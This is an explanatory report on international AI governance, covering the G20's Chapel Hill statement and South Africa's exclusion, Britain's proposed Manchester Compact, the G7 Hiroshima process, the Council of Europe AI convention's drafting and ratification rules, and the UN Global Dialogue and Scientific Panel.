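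The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly urged the United States to invite South Africa to Miami. South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said in October 2026 that his government had moved on from the summit and was already talking to Britain about the following year, according to Daily Maverick's *South Africa* (2026). Meyer added that South Africa would still attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in Washington in November.

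The South African government says it will attend the 2027 summit in Britain. Waiting out its exclusion probably made sense, as a quarrel among the other members could have left it no working G20 to return to. But it also meant that the United States faced few consequences for the exclusion, at least within the G20, where the other members carried on negotiating.

### What the ministers agreed on AI

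The main AI text of the American G20 presidency came out of a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. It opens in the name of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", a wording that allows for a member's absence. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the text won the full backing of the G20, including China and Russia, though "full" must mean only the members that were allowed to attend.

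In the first paragraph of their statement, the G20 innovation ministers ask members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". This sentence has more bearing on international AI governance than any other in the statement. Governments may still talk to each other about AI, but each should make its own rules. The G20's Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which the ministers adopted at the same meeting, repeat the sentence word for word.

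The principles favour light regulation. Under them, governments should fund basic research, help new technology reach the market and apply the rules they already have for each sector. Any new regulation should concentrate on problems that existing rules cannot handle. Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers promise to test uses of AI in public services, train workers and invest in supply chains. They also affirm that consumers will decide through competition which AI models suit them best.

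The ministers say very little about the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley. They mention protecting people from risks and call throughout for AI to be "secure and trustworthy", but they use the word "safety" only once, in a passage on how AI could help trading partners compare their test data. They do not mention loss of human control.

The passage on copyright shows how consensus drafting works. Some governments want AI companies to obtain permission before training on protected works, while others rely on exceptions that allow some uses without it. The ministers name both approaches, note that each has been important in some members' law, and leave the matter to each country's legal process. All the members could accept this text because it didn't require any of them to give up their position.

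National sovereignty similarly suits both China and an American government that dislikes international regulation. That same week, an account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. A government with that suspicion loses nothing by agreeing that every country should govern AI for itself.

China accepted only part of the G20 finance ministers' separate statement, objecting to the language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The G20 can evidently publish a text that a member only partly supports.

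There isn't much evidence that South Africa's exclusion made the AI statement possible. South Africa might have asked for more on development or inequality, the themes of its own presidency, but it might also have signed, as Brazil, India and the African Union did.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain, by contrast, wants to use its own G20 presidency to reach a global AI agreement, with itself as an honest broker. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, first proposed this in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, that the aim was a "Manchester Compact". The leaders are to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

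The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other governments to agree:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness about risk.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the dangers, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
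- **Public benefit.** Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

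The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation. The independent checks would probably be the most demanding part for members. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". A government that agreed to this might have to require, or at least persuade, its companies to admit inspectors. Britain plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It may therefore be asking others for promises that it has not yet put into its own legislation.

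Under consensus, any member can block the compact by objecting. Argentina's objection formally counts for as much as America's, but Britain could accept a compact without Argentina. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American owner. If the United States refuses, the promise to check developers will not bind the home government of the developers that matter most. China has similar leverage because its companies are the main competitors. Neither government is likely to let outsiders inspect its companies unless the other does the same.

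The United States and China have both given reasons to expect trouble. In 2025 the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" over AI, quoted in Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. Chinese suspicion of American safety rules could easily extend to an inspection scheme designed in London.

Britain does have some earlier statements to build on. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the Johannesburg summit and said that humans must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. Burnham was careful to describe "guardrails" as Trump's own word. The September statement also accepts international discussions and risk-based regulation. A compact in which each government promises to apply the four guardrails at home could fit that language, but one that created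 an international inspectorate could not.

If a member still objects, Britain can publish a chair's summary, as it did for the testing plan at Bletchley. It can also record that the member accepts only part of the text, as happened with China and the finance ministers, or go ahead without the objector, as happened in Johannesburg. Each option would produce a text despite the veto, but none would commit the government that had used the veto.

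### The G7's Hiroshima process

Agreement is easier in the G7 than in the G20, because the G7 has fewer members and does not include China. Removing a country has also been easier. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other seven members of what was then the G8 suspended it, but Russia stayed in the G20 because enough members supported it.

The G7's main work on AI began in May 2023, when its leaders met in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency and started the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of negotiations on rules for the most advanced systems. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems.

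The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions. Developers should test their models for risks before and after release, watch for misuse, and publish what the models can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, protect their models against theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. In 2025 the OECD launched a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow the code. Outsiders can compare these reports, though a company can decline to submit one.

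The G7 then looked for support beyond its own members. In May 2024 the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 countries. India, Kenya and Singapore also joined, but China did not.

A supporting country outside the G7 is closest to an endorsing state. It can back the principles, encourage its companies to use the code and attend meetings of the supporters' group, but it has no vote in the G7. It also had no vote when the texts were written, because the supporters' group was formed six months after the G7 published them, so a country such as Kenya could only accept or decline the code as it stood.

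This arrangement lets the G7 gain wide support without negotiating with dozens of governments, and it gives the supporting countries a ready-made text and a link to the group with little effort. But a long list of supporters is poor evidence that the code reflects their priorities, because a country that wanted, say, a promise of affordable access to AI could not make its support conditional on one.

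### The "trusted partners" idea at Evian

Membership of the G7 and the G20 mostly determines who can negotiate about AI, but a country's status could also affect its access to the technology. Under one idea discussed at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, countries regarded as "trusted partners" could get access to advanced models that might be closed to others.

G7 governments have agreed on more conventional priorities. Meeting in Paris under the French presidency, their digital ministers settled on a list that included secure AI, AI openness and the online safety of minors, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. They linked openness to research collaboration and broader access to AI systems. A trusted-partner scheme would work against both for any country left off the list.

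There is a reasonable case for such a scheme. If a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, its developer has good reason to be careful about which governments and companies use it. A known list of partners could also let allies share a dangerous model that the developer would otherwise withhold.

The hard part would be deciding which countries to trust. A list based on security standards would give an excluded country something to work towards. If the decision depended on diplomatic relations, a country could lose access over a dispute that had nothing to do with AI, much as South Africa lost its place at the G20 meetings. It would also matter whether the G7 had to agree on each country or the developer's home government could decide alone. If home governments decided alone, the United States would control most of the list, because so many leading developers are American.

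## The Council of Europe AI convention: how non-members helped write it and who can join

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The commitments on AI from the summits, the G7 and the G20 are all voluntary. The foreign ministers of the Council's member states adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

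States that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement. The convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. For example, governments must make sure that people can contest an important decision that an AI system made about them.

Critics often blame the treaty's gaps on the United States, which had no vote on it. The evidence largely supports them about the gaps in how the treaty covers private companies, but the United States seems to have wanted stronger text on national security than the treaty contains.

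### The plenary and the drafting group

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which succeeded CAHAI, negotiated the convention between April 2022 and March 2024. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 non-member states. Five of the non-members (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) are observers to the Council of Europe as a whole. The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry were observers in the committee.

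As in CAHAI, non-member states could argue for their own wording, but only member states could vote. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, whose countries held 27 of the 46 votes.

The full committee met ten times, but a smaller drafting group prepared the text. The committee decided to set up this group at its second meeting, in September 2022. The Council of Europe's record of the third meeting describes the group as "composed of potential Parties" and reporting to the plenary. The United States and Uruguay could therefore join it, but companies and civil society groups could not. Non-member states could take part in nearly every way that members could, but they could not vote.

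The United States reportedly asked for the closed group to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the committee never formally agreed to this, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded the proposal as agreed. The official record describes it as a decision of the committee. It also shows that the committee heard the observers' objections in January 2023 and declined to change the arrangement, so even if the original decision was irregular, the members let it stand. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) reports that the UK and some EU governments sided with the United States on confidentiality, and that the Commission gave up its preference for open drafting.

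### How the clause on companies changed

The published drafts show when the treatment of private companies changed. Stoyanova (2025) compares the drafts clause by clause in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date | Draft | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Zero Draft | Covered on the same terms as public bodies |
| January 2023 | Revised Zero Draft | Covered on the same terms as public bodies |
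| July 2023 | Consolidated Working Draft | Direct coverage removed |
| December 2023 | Draft after the second reading | Still in dispute |
| March 2024 | Final draft | Each party must address the risks but chooses how |

The convention's early drafts covered a bank that used AI to decide on loans in the same way as a tax office that used it to pick people for audits. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, unless a government opted in to covering other companies. The European Commission wanted those other companies covered unless a government opted out. The difference mattered most for governments that took no decision, which would have had full duties concerning these companies under the European proposal and none under the American one.

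The Biden administration took this position because Congress had not agreed on how to regulate AI, and existing law gave the administration far more power over federal agencies and their contractors than over other companies. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the American approach.

Euractiv reported on the American-led push in June 2023, in an article reproduced as *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). A month later, the committee's chair and secretariat published a draft that did not directly cover companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate at the January 2024 plenary, in which the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reports that the talks were still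 close to collapse in the final week of negotiations in March.

The compromise is in Article 3 of the convention, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces in full. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do.

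Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in model, with the compulsory declaration as a concession to the Commission. That is mostly right, but a pure opt-in would have let a government ignore private companies altogether. According to the explanatory report, a party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it need not pass a new law, and voluntary measures may be enough. A government could probably meet this obligation with an industry code of conduct that addressed the risks.

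### The national security exemption

The positions were almost reversed on national security. Hoxtell reports that the United States wanted the convention to cover AI used for national security, while the European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree.

The EU was negotiating its own AI Act at the same time. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states insisted on a wider exemption, and once they had it, the Commission took the same position in Strasbourg. The EU still gives this reason in a later proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor. The proposal notes that the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and that the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

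American officials had a strategic argument for including national security in the treaty. Countries such as China could then not join without accepting limits on their security services' use of AI. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the final accession rules let a single party keep China out anyway. The officials also thought that democracies should not set an example of making exceptions for themselves, an argument that does not depend on who joins.

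By the summer of 2023, campaigners were organising against an exemption for national security. In July, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) called for no blanket exemptions for national security or defence. In September, civil society groups proposed that the treaty either leave out national security or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights. Any restriction would need to have a clear basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The conference of international NGOs at the Council of Europe stressed in CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) that the European Convention on Human Rights is the basis for the Council's cooperation with other countries.

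In the final text, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. Hoxtell credits civil society with this qualification. The explanatory report adds that measures that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, which is close to the test the campaigners had proposed. But it presents this as a duty that states already have under other treaties, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

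The exemption does not cover ordinary police work, so the convention applies to an AI system that helps detectives investigate burglaries, even if an intelligence agency uses the same software for exempt purposes. The treaty excludes national defence entirely because defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit.

### How much the non-members shaped the text

The Council of Europe does not publish negotiating positions, so it is hard to document what any one government achieved. When Stoyanova asked for them in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not publicly accessible. The committee's chair had also told delegates off for leaks in early 2023. The remaining sources are the published drafts, press reports based on the leaks, and later interviews. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, including a government participant, a Commission representative and two members of the committee's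 bureau. Interviewees may overstate their own side's role, though Hoxtell's came from different sides.

There is a strong case that the United States influenced how the convention treats companies. The reported American demand, the change in the July 2023 draft and the threats not to sign are all consistent with this, and Hoxtell's interviews support it. The United States had no vote, but it could refuse to sign, and many EU governments wanted its signature. France, Germany, Spain, several other EU countries and the Commission thought broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text.

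The UK was a full member of the organisation with a vote, although Akin Gump lists it among the countries "only participating as observers". Some of the pressure on the clause therefore came from within the organisation. It is unclear whether the UK would have kept up that pressure without the United States, or whether it would have succeeded alone.

Non-members had little to do with the treaty's other weak points. The convention largely exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments resisted strict rules on research, according to Hoxtell. In December 2020, CAHAI had also put forward the option of a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each state. It reasoned that detailed rules might be premature, that more states might join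 a framework convention, and that innovation would face fewer obstacles. The final treaty's general wording owes much to that choice, which came before the argument about companies.

On national security, the most influential non-member did not get its way. The evidence for its position is thinner because it comes mainly from the government participant and a civil society representative whom Hoxtell interviewed. The EU also strongly influenced the timing of the talks. The Commission slowed them until it had its negotiating mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring.

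The 11 non-members do not all deserve equal credit or blame. Accounts of the dispute over companies name the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. There is no comparable public evidence that Peru or Costa Rica, for example, changed any major provision, although they had the same formal rights in the committee.

### Whether the concessions were worth making

Critics see the treaty's treatment of companies as its main failure, since private companies develop most AI and make many of the decisions that affect people's rights. Civil society groups had demanded equal coverage of the public and private sectors in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI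 Treaty*.

Individual rights also became vaguer. The early drafts gave people a right to human review and a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Negotiators removed the first in the July 2023 draft and the second in the final negotiations. Under the final text, each party instead "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are told when they are interacting with AI. Stoyanova concludes that the concrete level of protection fell, although she does not think the treaty's more abstract approach to risk necessarily makes the obligations weaker.

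Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. The Council of Europe had wanted a wider membership from early on. Its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had suggested a convention open to non-members, and CAHAI had recommended making it easy for states outside Europe to join. EU governments could also be flexible because the AI Act already regulated companies in their countries and the convention would not weaken it.

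The drafters' concessions, which weakened the clause on companies, brought in signatures from all five countries that had reportedly threatened to stay out. Israel, the UK and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Signing does not oblige a country to carry out the treaty, and none of the five had ratified it by late October 2026. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

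It may be too early to say that Europe was wrong to accept a weaker text in exchange for wider membership. Ratification is often slow, and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention did not enter into force until 1985. Even the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part as an observer and criticised the exemptions, recognised that the outcome was significant. But if Canada, Japan and the United States never ratify, Europe will have weakened the text without gaining the wider membership it sought.

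### Who has signed and who may still join

Article 30 allows three groups to sign: the Council of Europe's member states, the non-member states that took part in writing the convention, and the EU. The 11 non-members that took part therefore have a lasting right to sign. Australia is one of them and could sign now without anyone's approval, but New Zealand would need approval because it did not take part in the negotiations.

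The position on 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, was as follows.

| Group | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (19) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye |
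| Council of Europe members in the EU (27) | None separately | All 27 |
| Non-members that negotiated (11) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |
| European Union | Signed and ratified | – |

That makes 21 signatories. The most recent was Albania, on 15 June 2026.

All other states need an invitation to accede, and the Committee of Ministers can issue one only after the convention enters into force. Under Article 31, the Committee must first consult the parties and obtain their unanimous consent. It then votes on the invitation, which needs a two-thirds majority and the support of every party with a seat on the Committee.

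Suppose South Korea, which has expressed interest in becoming an observer, sought to join the convention when it was in force for the EU, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. All five would first have to consent, so Japan could block the invitation even though it has no seat on the Committee of Ministers. Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine would then also have to vote in favour in the Committee. Serbia, as a member state that had not joined the convention, would have a vote but no veto.

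Hoxtell calls the treaty "universally open to accession", and any state can in principle become a party. However, a state that did not help write the treaty can join only if all existing parties agree. The drafters wanted global reach, but this limit is understandable for a human rights treaty. Whether a state took part in the 2022–2024 negotiations therefore still affects its right to join.

### Five ratifications, three from member states

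Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The Dutch database listed no other ratification on 23 October, and none had been publicly reported by early December. Because the EU is a signatory, its ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states. The convention therefore needs at least four more ratifications, including those three.

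Here is how the rule would apply to some possible combinations:

- **The EU, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.** Three member states have ratified, but the total is only four. The convention is not in force.
- **The EU, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland.** The total is five, but only two are member states. The convention is not in force.
- **The EU, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.** Both conditions are met.

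If the last necessary ratification came on 10 February 2027, the three-month waiting period would end on 10 May and the convention would enter into force on 1 June. Even if four more governments ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. A signatory that ratifies later has its own waiting period of the same length.

The EU's 27 countries make up more than half of the Council of Europe's members, but none of them has signed in its own name. Unless some do, the three required ratifications from member states will have to come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. A small state's ratification, such as San Marino's, would count as much as Britain's.

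The convention has no parties yet. The EU has consented to be bound and is waiting for others to do the same, and its member states have not ratified separately. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* incorrectly describes the EU and individual member states as "now formally party to the framework".

### The Conference of the Parties

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. They will discuss how the treaty is working, exchange information and consider changes to it. They can also recommend how to interpret a provision. These recommendations are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

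Only parties have a right to a seat in the Conference, and signing the treaty is not enough to become one. The United States could therefore be left out of the body that interprets a treaty it did much to shape. The drafters encourage parties to invite signatories to share information on how they deal with AI's risks, but such an invitation does not give signatories a right to a seat. The Conference can also hold public hearings, and its rules of procedure will largely determine what outsiders may attend.

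The parties have to adopt those rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, which gives the early parties unusual power. If there were only five, any of them could hold up the rules by persistently objecting, and governments that joined later would find the rules already in place. Hoxtell thinks this could encourage some states to ratify early. The EU has an obvious interest in doing so, though its voting rights in the Conference are a separate matter.

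Within two years of joining, each party must report on how it is carrying out Article 3, and it must report periodically after that. The Conference has no power to fine a party or order it to change its laws. If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method, and the Conference can help if both agree.

Parties from outside the Council of Europe do not have quite the same standing as member states. They must each pay towards the Conference's costs, while the Council's ordinary budget covers the members' share. They also have no seat on the Committee of Ministers, which must approve any amendment. But an approved amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it, so Japan, for example, could block one if it joined.

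The parties can restrict a country's participation if it has left the Council of Europe after serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers can take similar action against a party that was never a member by ending its relations with that country. The convention at least specifies who may exclude a party and on what grounds, whereas South Africa's year outside the G20 depended on the host's decision.

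### The same status with different duties

A party's status does not fully determine its obligations, because Article 3 allows it to choose how to deal with private companies. By October 2026, three signatories had declared their choice:

- **Norway** will apply the convention's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to private actors.
- **The EU** will apply the same chapters to private actors that market, provide or use AI systems in the EU. It will do this through the AI Act, and other EU laws may contribute.
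- **Ukraine** will take "other appropriate measures" regarding private actors. It does not specify them.

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants. Once Norway is a party, it will have to apply the convention's provisions on matters such as discrimination, transparency and complaints to the company. The EU will have the same general duty but will meet it through existing detailed legislation. Ukraine will have to address the risks to applicants' rights but could do so in a different way, perhaps including voluntary measures. If a public employment agency used the same system, Article 3 would require all three to apply the convention's provisions to it.

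The EU's declaration may be easier to enforce in practice than Norway's, because people can check it against a specific law. Norway's short declaration looks like the strongest promise because it has no qualification about which law will implement it. Even Chapters II to VI leave governments considerable freedom, because many of their provisions include phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where appropriate".

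The other 18 signatories, including the UK and the United States, have not yet declared what they would do about their companies, and they can wait until they ratify. Parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expect parties that start with "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but set no deadline.

Federal states can also limit their duties by reserving the right to take on obligations only as far as their division of powers allows, provided that the convention still applies to the central government. The central government must then inform its states or provinces about the provisions within their powers and encourage them to act. The convention allows no other reservations. Canada, Switzerland and the United States could all use this one when they ratify. A Canadian province, for example, might then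 have no duty under the treaty to change how its schools or hospitals use AI, even though Canada would be a party with the same status as Norway.

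## United Nations bodies: every member state has a seat

Every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly and, since August 2025, a place at a yearly UN meeting on AI. It does not need a host's invitation, as it would for an AI summit, or the consent of the countries already taking part, as a newcomer to the Council of Europe convention would.

That month, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who report to the Dialogue. Both deal only with non-military AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately under an older arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single government can block a decision.

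| | Global Dialogue | Scientific Panel | CCW talks on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a seat | All 193 UN member states | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | The treaty's 128 parties |
| Who else takes part | UN observers, international organisations, registered companies and civil society groups | Outside experts whom the Panel consults | Observers, including the Red Cross and campaign groups |
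| What comes out | A summary by the two co-chairs | An annual report that does not prescribe policy | Decisions of the parties, possibly a new protocol |
| Can one state stop it? | No | No | Yes |

### What resolution 79/325 allows

UN member states agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

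Under the resolution, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" discuss cooperation and share experience on seven subjects, including safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

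That summary is the only document the resolution requires from each session. Governments do not negotiate it, and the Dialogue has no power to adopt rules. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue says this design is deliberate and lets every country take part on an equal footing. Small delegations probably benefit, since they rarely have enough people to follow a negotiation line by line. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary has less political weight because nobody negotiated it. This makes it hard to criticize a government for ignoring it.

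The resolution provides for one attempt at agreement, requiring the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The co-chairs must consider the earlier summaries and contributions from stakeholders, but companies and civil society groups have no right to join the consultations. The resolution does not specify what happens if governments cannot agree.

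### Who may attend and who gets to speak

Every member state may attend the Dialogue. For the first session, a government only had to send a formal note listing its delegation. Companies, universities and civil society groups needed a nomination letter signed by the head of the organisation or department, according to the United Nations registration page. The organisers reviewed every request, and nobody could attend as a private individual.

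Non-state participants are therefore guests in the sense used here. They had to register for the 2026 session, and Global Partners Digital, which rates the Dialogue "partly open" to civil society, warns them not to assume they will get into the next one. Voluntary contributors such as the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry helped some participants from developing countries with the cost of attending.

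The resolution contains no speaking rules. At the launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, the organisers listed member states and General Assembly observers as speakers and placed non-governmental speakers at intervals between them. They chose the civil society speakers from those who had asked to speak when registering. Countries had three minutes each and groups of countries had five, and the microphone cut off automatically when the time ran out, according to the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025).

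The programme allowed 125 minutes for these statements, enough for 41 speakers at three minutes each. Even if every speaker had represented a single member state, more than three-quarters of member states would not have had a turn. A country without a turn could still speak through a group or submit its views in writing before the Geneva session.

Non-state participants had a larger role in Geneva. A member state and a stakeholder representative co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions, and others could sign up to speak.

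The UN's permanent observers include two states, the Holy See and Palestine, and many international organisations. They can attend General Assembly meetings and speak at many of them but cannot vote. The EU has wider rights than most observers. On 19 June 2026 the Holy See (2026) spoke at the Assembly's first session with the Scientific Panel's co-chairs and welcomed the Panel's mandate to assess AI's risks.

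Observers could also attend the Dialogue, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Dialogue takes no votes, so observers there lose little by not being full members. Observer status matters more when the General Assembly decides something, such as who sits on the Panel.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. By the UN's count, it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. More than 1,000 other organisations took part.

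*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the meeting as the first international one on AI to bring together every UN member state. All 193 could attend, but according to UN figures at least 30 did not. Turnout was still well above the 118 or so countries at the New Delhi summit five months earlier.

The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke for China in the discussion on AI divides. He called the UN the "main channel" for this work and wanted it to focus on building capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also defined digital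 sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides.

Jia's message suited the audience. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew 1,532 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first. A forum of all governments will therefore tend to have different priorities from one dominated by researchers or civil society.

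The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary some time later. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
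- Governments and developers must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these points is about safe, secure and trustworthy AI, although that was one of the four themes in Geneva. The last point comes closest, as its fuller version in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions making different countries' approaches work together. The list is closer to the governments' priorities than to those of the other groups, which may reflect what people said in the room or what two ambassadors thought their colleagues would accept.

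At the Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for sharing help with AI capacity. He also pressed for a global fund for AI. An online hub listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives from governments and others. These are all voluntary, and the commitments came from whoever chose to submit one.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China but could help other countries align their technical rules. At the Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. In Chatham House's account, this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that regulators in different countries can all use. That seems a realistic aim for a body without powers, because a government can adopt a common reporting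 form without waiting for the United States or China. The form would be less useful, though, if the companies with the most advanced models did not fill it in.

### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors to chair it, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

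Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors because they must also run the consultations on common understandings. The American objection to UN involvement in AI, described below, could make even a short text hard to agree on. They could seek wording that commits governments to little, as the G20 ministers did in Chapel Hill, or report that governments disagreed.

Any common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. The resolution calls for the Dialogue to meet every year but names a place only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought its mandate covered only one more session. The Assembly can vote on whether the Dialogue continues, so the United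 States could not end it alone.

### Choosing the Panel's 40 experts

People could apply to join the Panel without being nominated by a government. The UN held an open call for applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them all to three-year terms on 12 February 2026.

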